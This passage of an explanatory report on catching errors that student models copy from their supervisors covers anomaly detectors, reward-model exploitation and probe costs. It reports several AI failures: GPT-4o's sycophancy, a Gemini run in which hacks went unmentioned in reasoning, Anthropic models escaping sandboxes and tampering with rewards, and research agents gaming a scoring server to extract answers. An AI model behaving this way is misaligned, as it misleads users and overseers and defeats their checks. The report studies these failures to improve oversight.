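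That leaves population and sentiment as the real failures. On population, the trusted and test questions also differed unintentionally, because the answer was "yes" to all the easy questions and "no" to all the hard ones with a "correct" name. Mistral scored perfectly under the same conditions, so the imbalance did not make detection impossible. Johnston and colleagues wonder whether anomalies are harder to find in more capable models, but two models are too few to tell.

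Online detectors did worse. The plain Mahalanobis distance on activations averaged 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama. The *local outlier factor*, which compares an example with its nearest trusted neighbours, averaged 0.85 and 0.76. Two more specialised detectors did poorly on Mistral. An activation probe trained to recognise common misconceptions scored 0.64, and a test of whether the model changed its answer when the question was rephrased scored 0.51.

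Running several detectors helps less than one might hope, because some detectors mostly succeed and fail together. Across tasks and layers, the scores of the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97. Detectors based on *attribution*, an estimate of how much each part of the network affects the final yes-or-no answer, were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60. On the implication task with Mistral, the local outlier factor scored 0.51 on activations and 0.96 on attributions. But attribution was worse overall on Llama, and simply joining the two kinds of data did not improve the results.

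Mistral's 0.94 matches the 2023 average, but unlike the 2023 detectors, its detector had access to the unlabelled test questions. The online figures of 0.82 and 0.74 are a closer comparison, although the tasks and the detectors' inputs also differ. To isolate the effect of the names, Johnston and colleagues ran the Mahalanobis detector on Mistral with and without the extra names. The extra names improved detection only on modular addition and often made it much worse on the other tasks, so at least part of the earlier success came from the name itself.

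### Tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for detecting measurement tampering* (2023) provides an experimental counterpart to the vault in which a camera still shows a diamond after it has gone. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues generated stories and questions about them, and gave each question a true answer and a "measurement" supplied by a fallible rule. According to Johnston and colleagues, the detector trains on a trusted set in which the measurements agree with the truth, and is scored by its AUROC for spotting false measurements elsewhere.

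Mallen and colleagues point out that Roger and colleagues did not train the true answers into their models, which makes their setup closer to ordinary post-training than the quirky models are.

### Outputs that exploit a reward model

In reinforcement learning, a developer can compare a model's responses with the ones it gave before the training began. *InfoRM* (2024) does this inside a specially trained reward model with an *information bottleneck*. The reward model compresses each response into a short list of numbers, and its training favours numbers that predict which response people prefer while penalising any other information about the text. The *cluster separation index* measures how far responses have moved in this compressed space:

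1. Group the current responses into clusters.
2. Measure the distance dᵢ from the centre of each cluster to the nearest response from before reinforcement learning.
3. Multiply each distance by the number of responses nᵢ in the cluster and add the results, so that the index is Σ nᵢdᵢ.

If 100 responses form one cluster at a distance of 0.2, the index is 20. If ten of them move to a cluster at a distance of 6, it rises to 90 × 0.2 + 10 × 6, or 78. The index grows with the number of responses, so a developer has to use the same number at every checkpoint.

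*InfoRM* applied the index to a run with an ordinary reward model, and the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. Responses that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward model were mostly outliers in the compressed space. The index doesn't work in the internal space of an ordinary reward model, where outliers had little relation to exploitation. It also lags somewhat behind events and requires the developer to keep generating responses to test prompts.

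*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, replaces the index with the share of responses whose Mahalanobis distance from the responses before reinforcement learning exceeds the 99% limit. This measure has a natural scale, because the share should be about 1% if nothing has changed. If each response were represented by two numbers, the limit on the squared distance would be 9.21. Miao, Ding and colleagues tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 15 datasets. In the runs with ordinary reward models, the share stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. Responses that exploited the reward model had much larger distances than normal ones. In a comparison on one model and dataset, Mahalanobis distance clearly separated the two kinds of response, but Euclidean and cosine distance did not.

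Simpler measures of change are less informative. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), whose survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* lists the index among methods for use during training, note that KL divergence from the starting model doesn't distinguish between kinds of change. A model can exploit a reward model badly while its divergence stays small, and a large divergence can be harmless. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, gave the reward model access to the student's activations and kept updating it. Their students moved further from the starting model than students with a fixed reward model, but performed better. The length-adjusted win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama rose from 28.4% to 34.5%. The survey also describes a signal that takes less computation, a sharp drop in the total size of the activations in the student's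 last layer, which seems to accompany responses that ignore the prompt.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the results with the bottleneck. First, GPT-4 decided which responses counted as exploitation, using guidelines that list excessive caution, missing the point of the request, and long or repetitive text. These faults change the character of a response, so one would expect them to show up as outliers, but a fluent, confident and wrong answer like those that fooled the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study might not. Second, the bottleneck keeps whatever predicts the annotators' choices. If annotators consistently prefer answers with citations, training does not push the reward model to filter citations out.

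Using a detector to steer training also makes it less reliable. Wang and colleagues warn that a signal developers use to stop or penalise training comes under the same optimisation pressure as the reward. Miao and colleagues, for example, subtract a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance from the reward. Their students then had few outliers, but this is weak evidence of less exploitation because the penalty and the test use the same distance. GPT-4's comparisons of the responses are better evidence. On prompts about harmful requests, it preferred the Mistral student trained with the penalty in 42.0% of cases and the one trained without it in 20.3%.

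### When the error is normal

All of these methods flag what is unusual, and a copied error may not be unusual. A supervisor's systematic error appears throughout the training data, including any part the developer trusts without checking. If annotators reward agreement with the user on every topic, agreement is normal in the training data, and a detector would be more likely to flag a response that disagrees. Comparing responses with those from before reinforcement learning has the same problem if the people who wrote the earlier demonstrations shared the annotators' habits.

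The opposite mistake is to treat every flag as an error. In Johnston and colleagues' tests, the faulty rule often happened to give the correct answer. On those questions the offline detector still separated the two kinds of name, with an AUROC of 0.93 on Mistral and 0.81 on Llama, compared with 0.96 and 0.77 where the rule gave the wrong answer. The detector may have picked up the model's use of the faulty rule, which would be a success. But it also scored 1.00 on modular addition with Mistral, which had barely learned to treat the two kinds of name differently, so there it was probably responding to the names in the prompt.

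A developer faces this ambiguity with the student that reverses double negatives. If the trusted set contains no double negatives, the detector may flag all of them because they are unusual sentences, and it would do the same for a student that answered them correctly. Adding double negatives to the trusted set doesn't help, because this student reverses every one. The developer has no example of it handling a double negative correctly, and adding the reversed ones would train the detector to treat the error as normal.

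A control student trained on correct labels can help separate these cases. The developer fits the same kind of detector to each student, using the same trusted questions, and compares how the two detectors respond to double negatives. If both detectors flag them, they are probably reacting to the type of question. If only the detector for the supervisor's student flags them, the supervisor's labels have probably changed how that student processes double negatives. If neither detector flags them, the supervisor's student may still have copied the error, and the developer needs independent answers to find out.

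## What post-training teams have reported

Companies that train commercial models often combine several supervisors in one run, and they rarely have independent answers for everything the model will be asked. A few have published accounts of training in which a supervisor rewarded the wrong thing. These are useful because they show which measures looked good at the time and what eventually revealed the fault.

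### User approval as a reward

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review.

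OpenAI trains these updates on ideal responses and then applies reinforcement learning with several weighted reward signals. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer responses that agree with them, and a model can learn that preference as easily as any other systematic error. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes made at the same time weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

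Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. To see how the changes could still favour flattery together, suppose the combined reward favours a candid answer over a flattering one by 0.10 points, and each of two changes cuts this margin by 0.06. Either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead by 0.04, but both together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.02, and training starts to favour it.

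OpenAI also evaluated the combined model, with mostly good results. Its offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. In an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small group of users and compares the results with the old model's, people seemed to like the update. But one of the measures in such tests is the thumbs-up rate, which was also the source of the new reward. The test therefore had the same weakness as a held-out set labelled by the original supervisor, since a model that had learned to exploit users' liking for agreement would score well.

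The only warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were not looking for sycophancy in particular, and some were more concerned about the model's tone. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but its pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update.

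The problem was clear after two days of monitoring the release. OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and then restored the earlier version of the model. It has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block releases over behaviour problems, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also promised changes to training.

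OpenAI calls its explanation of the cause an early assessment, and it does not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal to see whether the flattery disappeared. There is better evidence that the tests missed the flattery. A small set of probes might have caught it, for example by asking the model to judge the same business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's. A large difference between the two verdicts would have been a warning, even if nobody knew how good the plan was.

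### A penalty on written reasoning

Users could see that GPT-4o was flattering them, but in a case that Google disclosed in October 2026, the visible sign of *reward hacking* became rarer while the hacking itself increased. Reward hacking is when a model earns a reward through a shortcut without doing the task properly. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of such shortcuts.

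*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents Google's safety work on that model, including an account of a run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes it. The run was small, and no production model came from it. Because the reasoning was visible during grading, the model could avoid the penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it.

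During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

To compare these figures as counts, suppose there were 100 hacks at the start, about 11 of them unmentioned and 89 mentioned. If the 26% rise in suspicious features means 26% more hacks, there were 126 at the end, about 46 unmentioned and 80 mentioned. Unmentioned hacks would have quadrupled, while mentioned ones would have fallen by only about a tenth, far less than the 61% fall in the vocabulary. A developer who tracked only the vocabulary would have seen a large apparent improvement while the model was probably cheating more.

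The change showed up in the features of the solutions, a measure that did not depend on the reasoning. In a comparable run from after Google had removed the reasoning from view, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The comparison, as Cheng quotes it, covers only mentions, so the rise in hacking itself may have had another cause.

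In the passage Cheng quotes, Google says it analysed the run to estimate how training affected written reasoning. The result supports the earlier warning by Wang and colleagues about penalising a monitoring signal. A developer who added an activation probe's score to the reward would run the same risk.

### Faulty training environments at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has reported a similar accident and several other faults in its graders. In reinforcement learning, an *environment* is a task together with the software that runs it and scores the result. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a year in which the company built environments faster than it could check them.

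In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some environments mentioned a reviewer, but the model also wrote the notes on tasks that had none. It had learned a habit that was rewarded in some environments and applied it in others. The model also kept exploiting a reward for honesty by adding excessive caveats. Anthropic resumed training from an earlier checkpoint and changed the environments.

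The company also found that several misconfigurations had caused some of its runs to accidentally train on the model's written reasoning. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt the software and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments for reward hacking, broken tasks or misconfiguration.

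Anthropic's automated monitors correctly flagged some faulty environments, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives and the environments stayed in training. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

A simpler audit might have found the reasoning leak. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the outside group Redwood Research, puts the share of faulty environments at 8% and argues that reading 100 random samples of the exact input to the graders would probably have exposed them. If 8% of samples come from faulty environments, the chance that 100 samples include at least one of them is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or 99.98%. If only 1% do, the chance is still 63%. Whoever reads the samples must also know that the reasoning should not be there, and Redwood Research's estimate assumes clear instructions.

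Anthropic went further than OpenAI in testing its explanation. It suspected that faulty training environments had contributed to incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. To see what such environments can do, it trained a model on 80 real ones that earlier models had hacked or that reviewers had found hackable. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox (the sealed environment meant for its work), attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much.

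This shows that training on a high concentration of hackable environments can change a model's behaviour well beyond the tasks it trained on. How much the smaller share of faulty environments in ordinary training contributed to the incidents cannot be determined from this result, and Anthropic does not regard those environments as the only cause.

### Automated researchers and their scoring server

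In April 2026, a team at Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels, the problem Burns and colleagues posed in 2023. The agents had two supervisors: the weak model, which labelled the training data, and a scoring server, which gave them a score for how well each method worked.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters as the supervisor and one with 4 billion as the student. The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people preferred. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Then nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents worked in parallel for five days and shared findings on a forum. Their best method reached 0.97, nearly matching a student trained on correct labels. The agents' work took 800 hours in total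 and cost about $18,000.

The agents found several methods that beat the human result by a wide margin:

| Method | How it treats the weak labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast-consistent search with evolution strategy | Trusts labels that agree with an unsupervised truth direction, then favours students whose choice survives swapping the two responses | 0.93 |
| EM posterior | Estimates how likely each label is to be wrong, using the student's own opinion, and trains on corrected labels | 0.78 |
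| Overlap density | Keeps the half of the examples whose labels best fit the student's internal representation | 0.75 |
| MDL curriculum | Trains first on the labels the supervisor is most confident of, then on all of them | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Softens the labels of examples whose loss falls least during training | 0.62 |

Overlap density and epiplexity both treat a label as more trustworthy if the student can learn it easily. They would therefore be poor at catching errors with a simple pattern, such as the reversed double negatives. They may have succeeded here because this supervisor's mistakes were hard for the student to predict, as Burns and colleagues suspected was true of their own small models' mistakes.

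**How the agents gamed the score.** The researchers had removed all correct labels from the agents' working environment, but the agents could send predictions to the server as often as they liked and receive a PGR each time. Some tried many random seeds, kept the model with the best score and used it to train the next. The test set therefore worked as a validation set, and its scores became less reliable with repeated use, as a probe set's do. The 0.97 is probably somewhat too high as a result. The human methods were not developed with 800 hours of search against the same score.

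The agents also extracted correct answers directly from the server. They changed the prediction on one yes/no question, left the others alone and checked whether the score rose. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%. One more right answer raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points and PGR by 0.005, so an exact score shows which answer is correct. The agents did this for the five questions they were least sure of, which would add at most 0.025 to the PGR in this example, but someone could recover the whole answer key with a thousand submissions.

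The other two tasks were to judge whether solutions to mathematics and coding problems were correct, and in both the agents found ways to avoid the intended problem. In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was often right. In coding, they worked out which solutions probably came from the same language model and which of those models was more reliable, or they wrote tests and ran the programs. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had balanced the labels at every level of difficulty to prevent shortcuts, but none of them predicted these. When they patched these shortcuts, the agents found new ones. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was very low, around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work.

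They therefore let the agents search only on the chat task, which was harder to game, and kept the mathematics and coding tasks to check whether the methods transferred. They let themselves adjust a method's settings but not its components. The best method worked on both tasks. A second worked on mathematics but failed on coding, because it relied on the untrained student's judgement and the student was much worse at judging code.

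The test closest to practice gave the weakest result. Wen, Qiu and colleagues applied the EM posterior method to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training software, and it improved the score on a set of helpfulness preferences by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The method depends on the model having a clear preference of its own between responses, and the preferences they measured were too weak to correct many labels. They measured them only by having the model choose A or B in a single token, and they suspect that letting it reason first might work better. So far, this work provides no evidence that the large gains on small models carry over to a production pipeline.

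### Tests kept away from training

A common safeguard is a set of tests that is not used for training or for choosing between methods. Shifting the data does not by itself make a test independent. The automated researchers' test sets included harder problems and questions from other sources, but methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data scored well on those too, because they contained the same patterns. Wen, Qiu and colleagues recommend testing on entirely new datasets.

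Anthropic later used this approach when Claude searched for ways to reduce specific alignment failures in smaller models. Anthropic scored the methods on several benchmarks for each type of failure, then tested them on evaluations that Claude had not seen during the search. It also rejected any method that damaged the smaller model's general abilities, and had a monitoring agent read each proposed method before Claude could run it. The monitor looked for forbidden methods, which unseen tests can't detect because a model trained with one may still do well on new questions.

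Evaluators can sometimes detect cheating without an answer key by using coding problems that have no legitimate solution, because any program that passes the tests must have exploited them. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's published assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, describes such problems in a set of evaluations separate from the training environments. The model cheated on 37.5% of the problems, and on 20.0% when the prompt told it not to. Both rates were lower than those of earlier models, which is some evidence that the repairs to the training environments helped.

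An unseen test suite covers only the failures that somebody thought to include. In its later assessment of the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic writes that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that the model cannot solve without going beyond the permitted targets. OpenAI similarly added its sycophancy tests only after it had seen the problem in the GPT-4o update.

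### Copying that nobody notices

These accounts are a poor guide to how often supervisors mislead students. The companies chose what to publish and could report only the faults they had found. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year and described one bad update in detail. Readers cannot tell whether the others had a milder version of the problem or none at all, so they cannot work out from this account how often training on user ratings fails.

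The teams' reports usually don't isolate the cause either. Google's comparison run and Anthropic's deliberately corrupted model are exceptions, but each gives only a partial answer. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by a group led by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, introduces a formal framework for measuring more systematically which pressures in reinforcement learning make a given trait more common. With such measurements, a team in OpenAI's position could estimate how much the thumbs signal had contributed to the flattery, rather than relying on judgement as OpenAI did.

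Some faults produce no symptoms for a company to investigate. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, cite a game-playing agent whose reward was a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, which looked like seeking the coin. Its developers could tell the difference only by moving the coin.

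The same can happen with a property that nobody has yet thought to measure. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which makes that reasoning less reliable as evidence of what the model is doing. No one knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures it did not yet exist.

Copied factual errors are especially likely to go unreported. Flattery irritated enough people for OpenAI to notice within two days, but nobody would complain about a misconception that annotators, testers and users all share. Raters would score the model highly for repeating it, and the A/B test would show no problem. OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts give no copying rates. A team would need a probe set to measure them, because ratings alone are not enough.

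## Cost, false alarms and the order of checks

A probe set is the most direct way to measure copying, but people have to answer its questions, which is slow and expensive. The other checks are mostly cheaper, and each misses some kind of error. The table applies when a developer already has the supervisor's labels and a trained student.

| Check | Labels needed | Extra computation | Access to weights | Delay before a result | Errors it catches | Main blind spot |
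|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss and misfit | None | Almost none | No | None | Sudden changes during training | Cannot tell a corrected error from a lost skill |
| Second reference | None | One more answer per question | No | Minutes to hours | Errors that only one reference makes | Errors that both make |
| Activation probe | Hundreds to thousands of trusted answers | Almost none if the activations are on file | Yes | Seconds, after training | Errors where the activations contain the right answer | New formats, confident mistakes |
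| Anomaly detector | Trusted normal examples | Little | Usually | Seconds, after fitting | Unusual errors, including unforeseen ones | Errors that are common in the trusted examples |
| Planted errors | None beyond the planted ones | At least one training run | Enough to train the student | One training run | Errors like the planted one | Other kinds of error |
| Probe set | Hundreds of confirmed supervisor mistakes | A control student | Enough to train the control | Days to weeks | Any error its questions cover | Rare errors, missing topics |

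### The price of an answer

A short label from a language model costs far less than one from a person. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid about $0.083 for each crowd worker's label on a German TikTok comment and $0.001 for each label from GPT-5.2. This saving can disappear when an expensive model writes a longer judgement. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates that a judgement of about 10,000 tokens costs at most $0.0025 on a self-hosted model but about $0.36 on GPT-5.2 Pro. Three crowd workers labelled the same kind of example for £0.41 in total.

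Crowd work can cost more than its quoted price. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowd workers cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but the researchers also paid many people whose answers they discarded, so 100 usable answers cost $93.33. Annotators they recruited locally cost $68.75. People needed one to two hours for 100 examples.

Experts cost much more. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists a median advertised rate of $90 an hour on 4 December 2026 for mathematics and science work open to US residents. In law, medicine and finance, medians on individual platforms ranged from $24 to $300, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters offered attorneys $400. Physicians in *ProMedical* (2026) received $4 for each comparison of two medical answers, which took about half an hour. At $200 an hour, the rate US physicians received in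 *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), the same half hour would cost $100.

### The price of computation

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that having a second, comparably capable model read everything the first one reads can double the running cost. An activation probe avoids most of that cost because it uses activations the model has already computed. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a linear probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion. Kramár and colleagues put the running cost of their probes at less than a ten-thousandth of a language model's.

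These figures come from systems that detect dangerous requests, such as requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes for copied errors should need about as much compute, but their accuracy may differ. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) notes that probes used alone are less accurate than language-model classifiers, which is why developers often use both.

For a trust function, the classifier that reads a teacher's activations to decide which labels to keep, *Trust Functions* gives the total cost as roughly

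T × (L + U) + C × (eL + U).

Here T is the cost of one teacher answer, C the cost of running the classifier once, L the number of examples with known answers, U the number without, and e the number of training passes over the known answers. Suppose C is a ten-thousandth of T, L is 10,000, U is 100,000 and e is 20. The teacher runs 110,000 times. The classifier runs 300,000 times, which costs as much as 30 teacher answers. Almost all of the cost is therefore teacher inference, which the developer needs anyway to get the labels.

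The saving disappears if the developer did not store the activations, and the developer cannot use the method at all if the supervisor is a commercial model that returns only text. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) adds that developers must choose in advance what to look for and collect training data for it. This takes substantial effort, and the method can miss problems they did not anticipate.

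Training data for new formats can also be expensive. A simple linear probe that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks in very long prompts. Training a more complex probe on long prompts solved most of the problem but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

### False alarms in 100,000 labels

A detector may take very little compute to run, but someone has to review what it flags. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 training labels contain errors that a student could learn. A detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the correct labels. It returns 4,000 real errors and 9,500 false alarms, so only about 30% of the 13,500 flagged labels are wrong.

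Reviewing all 13,500 flags costs about $12,600 at $0.93 per usable crowd answer, or $3.15 for each error found. The review takes 135 to 270 hours, at one to two hours per 100 answers. Reviewing the same number of random labels would cost the same but find only 675 errors, so reviewers find about six times as many errors with the detector.

If errors are ten times rarer, the detector finds 400 of 500 and wrongly flags 9,950 correct labels, so only 3.9% of its 10,350 flags are actual errors. The total cost falls by less than a quarter, while the cost per error found rises to about $24. To bring the share of flags that are actual errors back to 30%, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

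| Reviewer | Price per label | 5,000 errors (13,500 flags) | 500 errors (10,350 flags) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, short label | $0.001 | $14 | $10 |
| Crowd worker, short comment | $0.083 | $1,121 | $859 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, long judgement | $0.36 | $4,860 | $3,726 |
| Crowd workers, usable answers only | $0.93 | $12,600 | $9,660 |
| Physician at *ProMedical*'s rate | $4 | $54,000 | $41,400 |
| US physician, half an hour at $200 an hour | $100 | $1,350,000 | $1,035,000 |

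A developer could also discard every flagged label without reviewing it. In the first case, this would leave 86,500 labels, 1.2% of them wrong. In the second, it would remove 400 wrong labels along with 9,950 correct ones. The discarded labels may also be the most useful. If a detector flags every double negative, for example, the student would have no examples left from which to learn to handle double negatives.

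When errors are rare, AUROC is a poor measure of a detector's usefulness. Suppose one detector scores 60% of the errors above every correct label and scores the rest at random. A second detector spreads the errors evenly among the top 40% of correct labels. Both have an AUROC of 0.8, but at a false-alarm rate of 1% the first catches 60% of the errors and the second catches 2.5%.

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues measure the area under the curve on a logarithmic scale, using only false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%. Kramár and colleagues instead set their thresholds by weighting false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

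### Combining checks

Developers can reduce the bill by running a cheap check on everything and an expensive one only on what the cheap check flags. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues write the cost as

total = cheap check + f × expensive check,

where f is the share of cases that go on to the expensive check. They use illustrative costs of 0.1% of the main model's computation for a linear probe and 25% for a large separate classifier. In Cunningham, Wei and colleagues' production test, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier. Together these figures give 0.1% + 0.055 × 25%, or about 1.5%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% for the actual system, compared with 23.7% for the previous one.

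The formula also applies to human review. If f is 13.5% and each answer costs $0.93, checking the 100,000 labels costs about $0.13 per label.

Whether to add a language model between the detector and the reviewers depends on what the reviewers cost. Suppose GPT-5.2 Pro could remove half of the 9,500 false alarms without losing a real error. It would cost $4,860 but save only $4,433 in crowd work. If physicians reviewed the items at $4 each, it would save $19,000 in physician fees.

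How much a second detector helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. The table gives the results for two detectors that each catch 80% of the 5,000 errors and flag 10% of the correct labels.

| Review a label if | Real errors flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| one detector flags it | 4,000 | 9,500 | 30% |
| both flag it, independent mistakes | 3,200 | 950 | 77% |
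| both flag it, correlation of 0.5 | 3,600 | 5,225 | 41% |
| either flags it, independent mistakes | 4,800 | 18,050 | 21% |
| either flags it, correlation of 0.5 | 4,400 | 13,775 | 24% |

If the detectors are independent, requiring both flags cuts the false alarms by 90%, and accepting either flag leaves 200 errors undetected. With a correlation of 0.5, requiring both flags removes less than half of the false alarms, and accepting either leaves 600 errors undetected. If the detectors always agree, the second one adds nothing, and a third detector of the same kind would probably miss the same errors.

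Checks that use different information are less likely to make the same mistakes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that an activation probe's scores were less correlated with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with the small classifier also worked better than combining the two classifiers, and used less compute. But the probe was trained on another classifier's labels. If two checks are trained on the supervisor's own labels, both could learn to accept its errors.

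In practice, cheap scores can select the examples, independent answers can settle which labels are wrong, and a fresh set can confirm the repair. For the 100,000 labels with 5,000 errors, a developer could proceed as follows:

1. Before training, set aside 10,000 of the labelled examples, which will contain about 500 errors.
2. Run the detector on them. It returns about 1,350 flags, of which 400 are real.
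3. Have people answer the flagged questions without seeing the supervisor's labels. This costs about $1,260 and confirms enough mistakes to estimate the student's copying rate within 5 points.
4. Check a random sample of the unflagged labels. About 1.2% of them are wrong, so 500 checks will find about six errors that the detector missed.
5. Compare the student with a control student. If excess copying is high, review the 12,150 flags among the other 90,000 labels, for about $11,340, then correct the labels and train again.
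6. Test the new student on questions that played no part in the earlier steps. About 340 flagged questions will contain 100 supervisor mistakes, enough for a margin of 10 points.

The detector in the second step must not use the student's answers. If it flags labels because the student disagrees with them, it will select mistakes that the student did not copy, and the copying rate will look too low. The fresh set should also include random questions, because a set chosen entirely by the detector will leave out the kinds of mistakes the detector misses.

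### Training on a check

A developer who has a good check may want to train the student to pass it. This can improve the student, but it makes a pass less informative. By Bayes' rule,

odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of students that learned the task / pass rate of students that copied).

Suppose a student is equally likely to have learned the task or copied its supervisor's mistakes, and 90% of students that learned the task pass the check, compared with 30% of those that copied. The ratio of these pass rates is 3, so a student that passes has a 75% chance of having learned the task. If developers then train every student on the check until 95% of both groups pass, the ratio falls to 1. A student that passes then has only a 50% chance of having learned the task, assuming the training hasn't changed how many students copy.

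*Validating* a model, which means using a check only to accept or reject it after training, avoids most of this problem. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, compares two ways to find a French speaker in the street. Asking people to translate a phrase finds someone who speaks French, but offering £1 million to the first person who can say it in French finds whoever walks past first, because anyone would look it up for that much money.

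According to the post, validation is weak when good models are rare. If 1% of models are good, and good ones are twice as likely to pass, a model that passes has only about a 2% chance of being good. Repeated attempts weaken validation further. If a training method always produces students that copy, and each has an independent 30% chance of passing, a developer who trains five has an 83% chance of getting at least one that passes.

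Keeping every useful signal out of training would be wasteful, but the signals a developer leaves out determine what they can still measure. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to that post, argues that ordinary training objectives already contain many signals related to what developers want, and that some signals are more useful in training while others are more useful held back for measurement.

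For copied errors, this suggests training on most of the confirmed corrections, since they replace wrong labels with right ones, and reserving a sample for testing. Training on a score from an activation probe or an anomaly detector is riskier, because it can improve the score by changing whatever the detector responds to while the student still makes the mistake. Similarly, Google's model mentioned its shortcuts less often after its reasoning was accidentally penalized.

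A reserved check can also become less useful if it resembles one that developers trained on. To test for this, they can plant an error, train a student to satisfy one check, count directly how often the error still occurs, and see whether the reserved check still detects the remaining cases.

### Detecting errors or buying better labels

Money budgeted for detecting copied errors could instead buy better labels from the start. Khan and Misri provide some support for this when the errors follow a pattern. With fixed, plausible errors in 20% of 2,818 training labels, their student was about as accurate as one trained on 455 clean labels, so clean labels would have been the better purchase at up to six times the price per label. With random errors, the 2,818 labels were worth about 1,098 clean ones, so the break-even price of a clean label was about two and a half times that of a flawed one.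 Both estimates depend on single runs and a fitted curve.

But the same study suggests that finding and correcting a small number of errors can be better value than buying more labels. Another model disagreed with 3.5% of the test labels. If the same share of the training labels is wrong, there are about 99 errors. Khan and Misri estimate that errors at this rate would lower the student's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points if they followed a pattern and by 0.1 points if they were random. On their fitted curve, gaining one point takes about 1,100 new labels. Correcting 99 patterned errors would therefore help more than adding 1,100 labels, while correcting 99 random ones would help only about as much as adding 100.

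Filtering can also work almost as well as buying correct labels, as it did in the general-knowledge tests in *Trust Functions*. But it requires many correct answers to similar questions, which a developer with an unusual task may not have.

A large difference in price between labels can outweigh a difference in quality. Hakimi and colleagues trained classifiers to detect hostility to immigrants, some on 24,774 labels from GPT-5.2, which cost $28, and others on 3,800 human labels, which cost $316. The classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels did better. Four methods of choosing which comments to label did not reliably beat random choice, but they were meant to find informative comments, not wrong labels.

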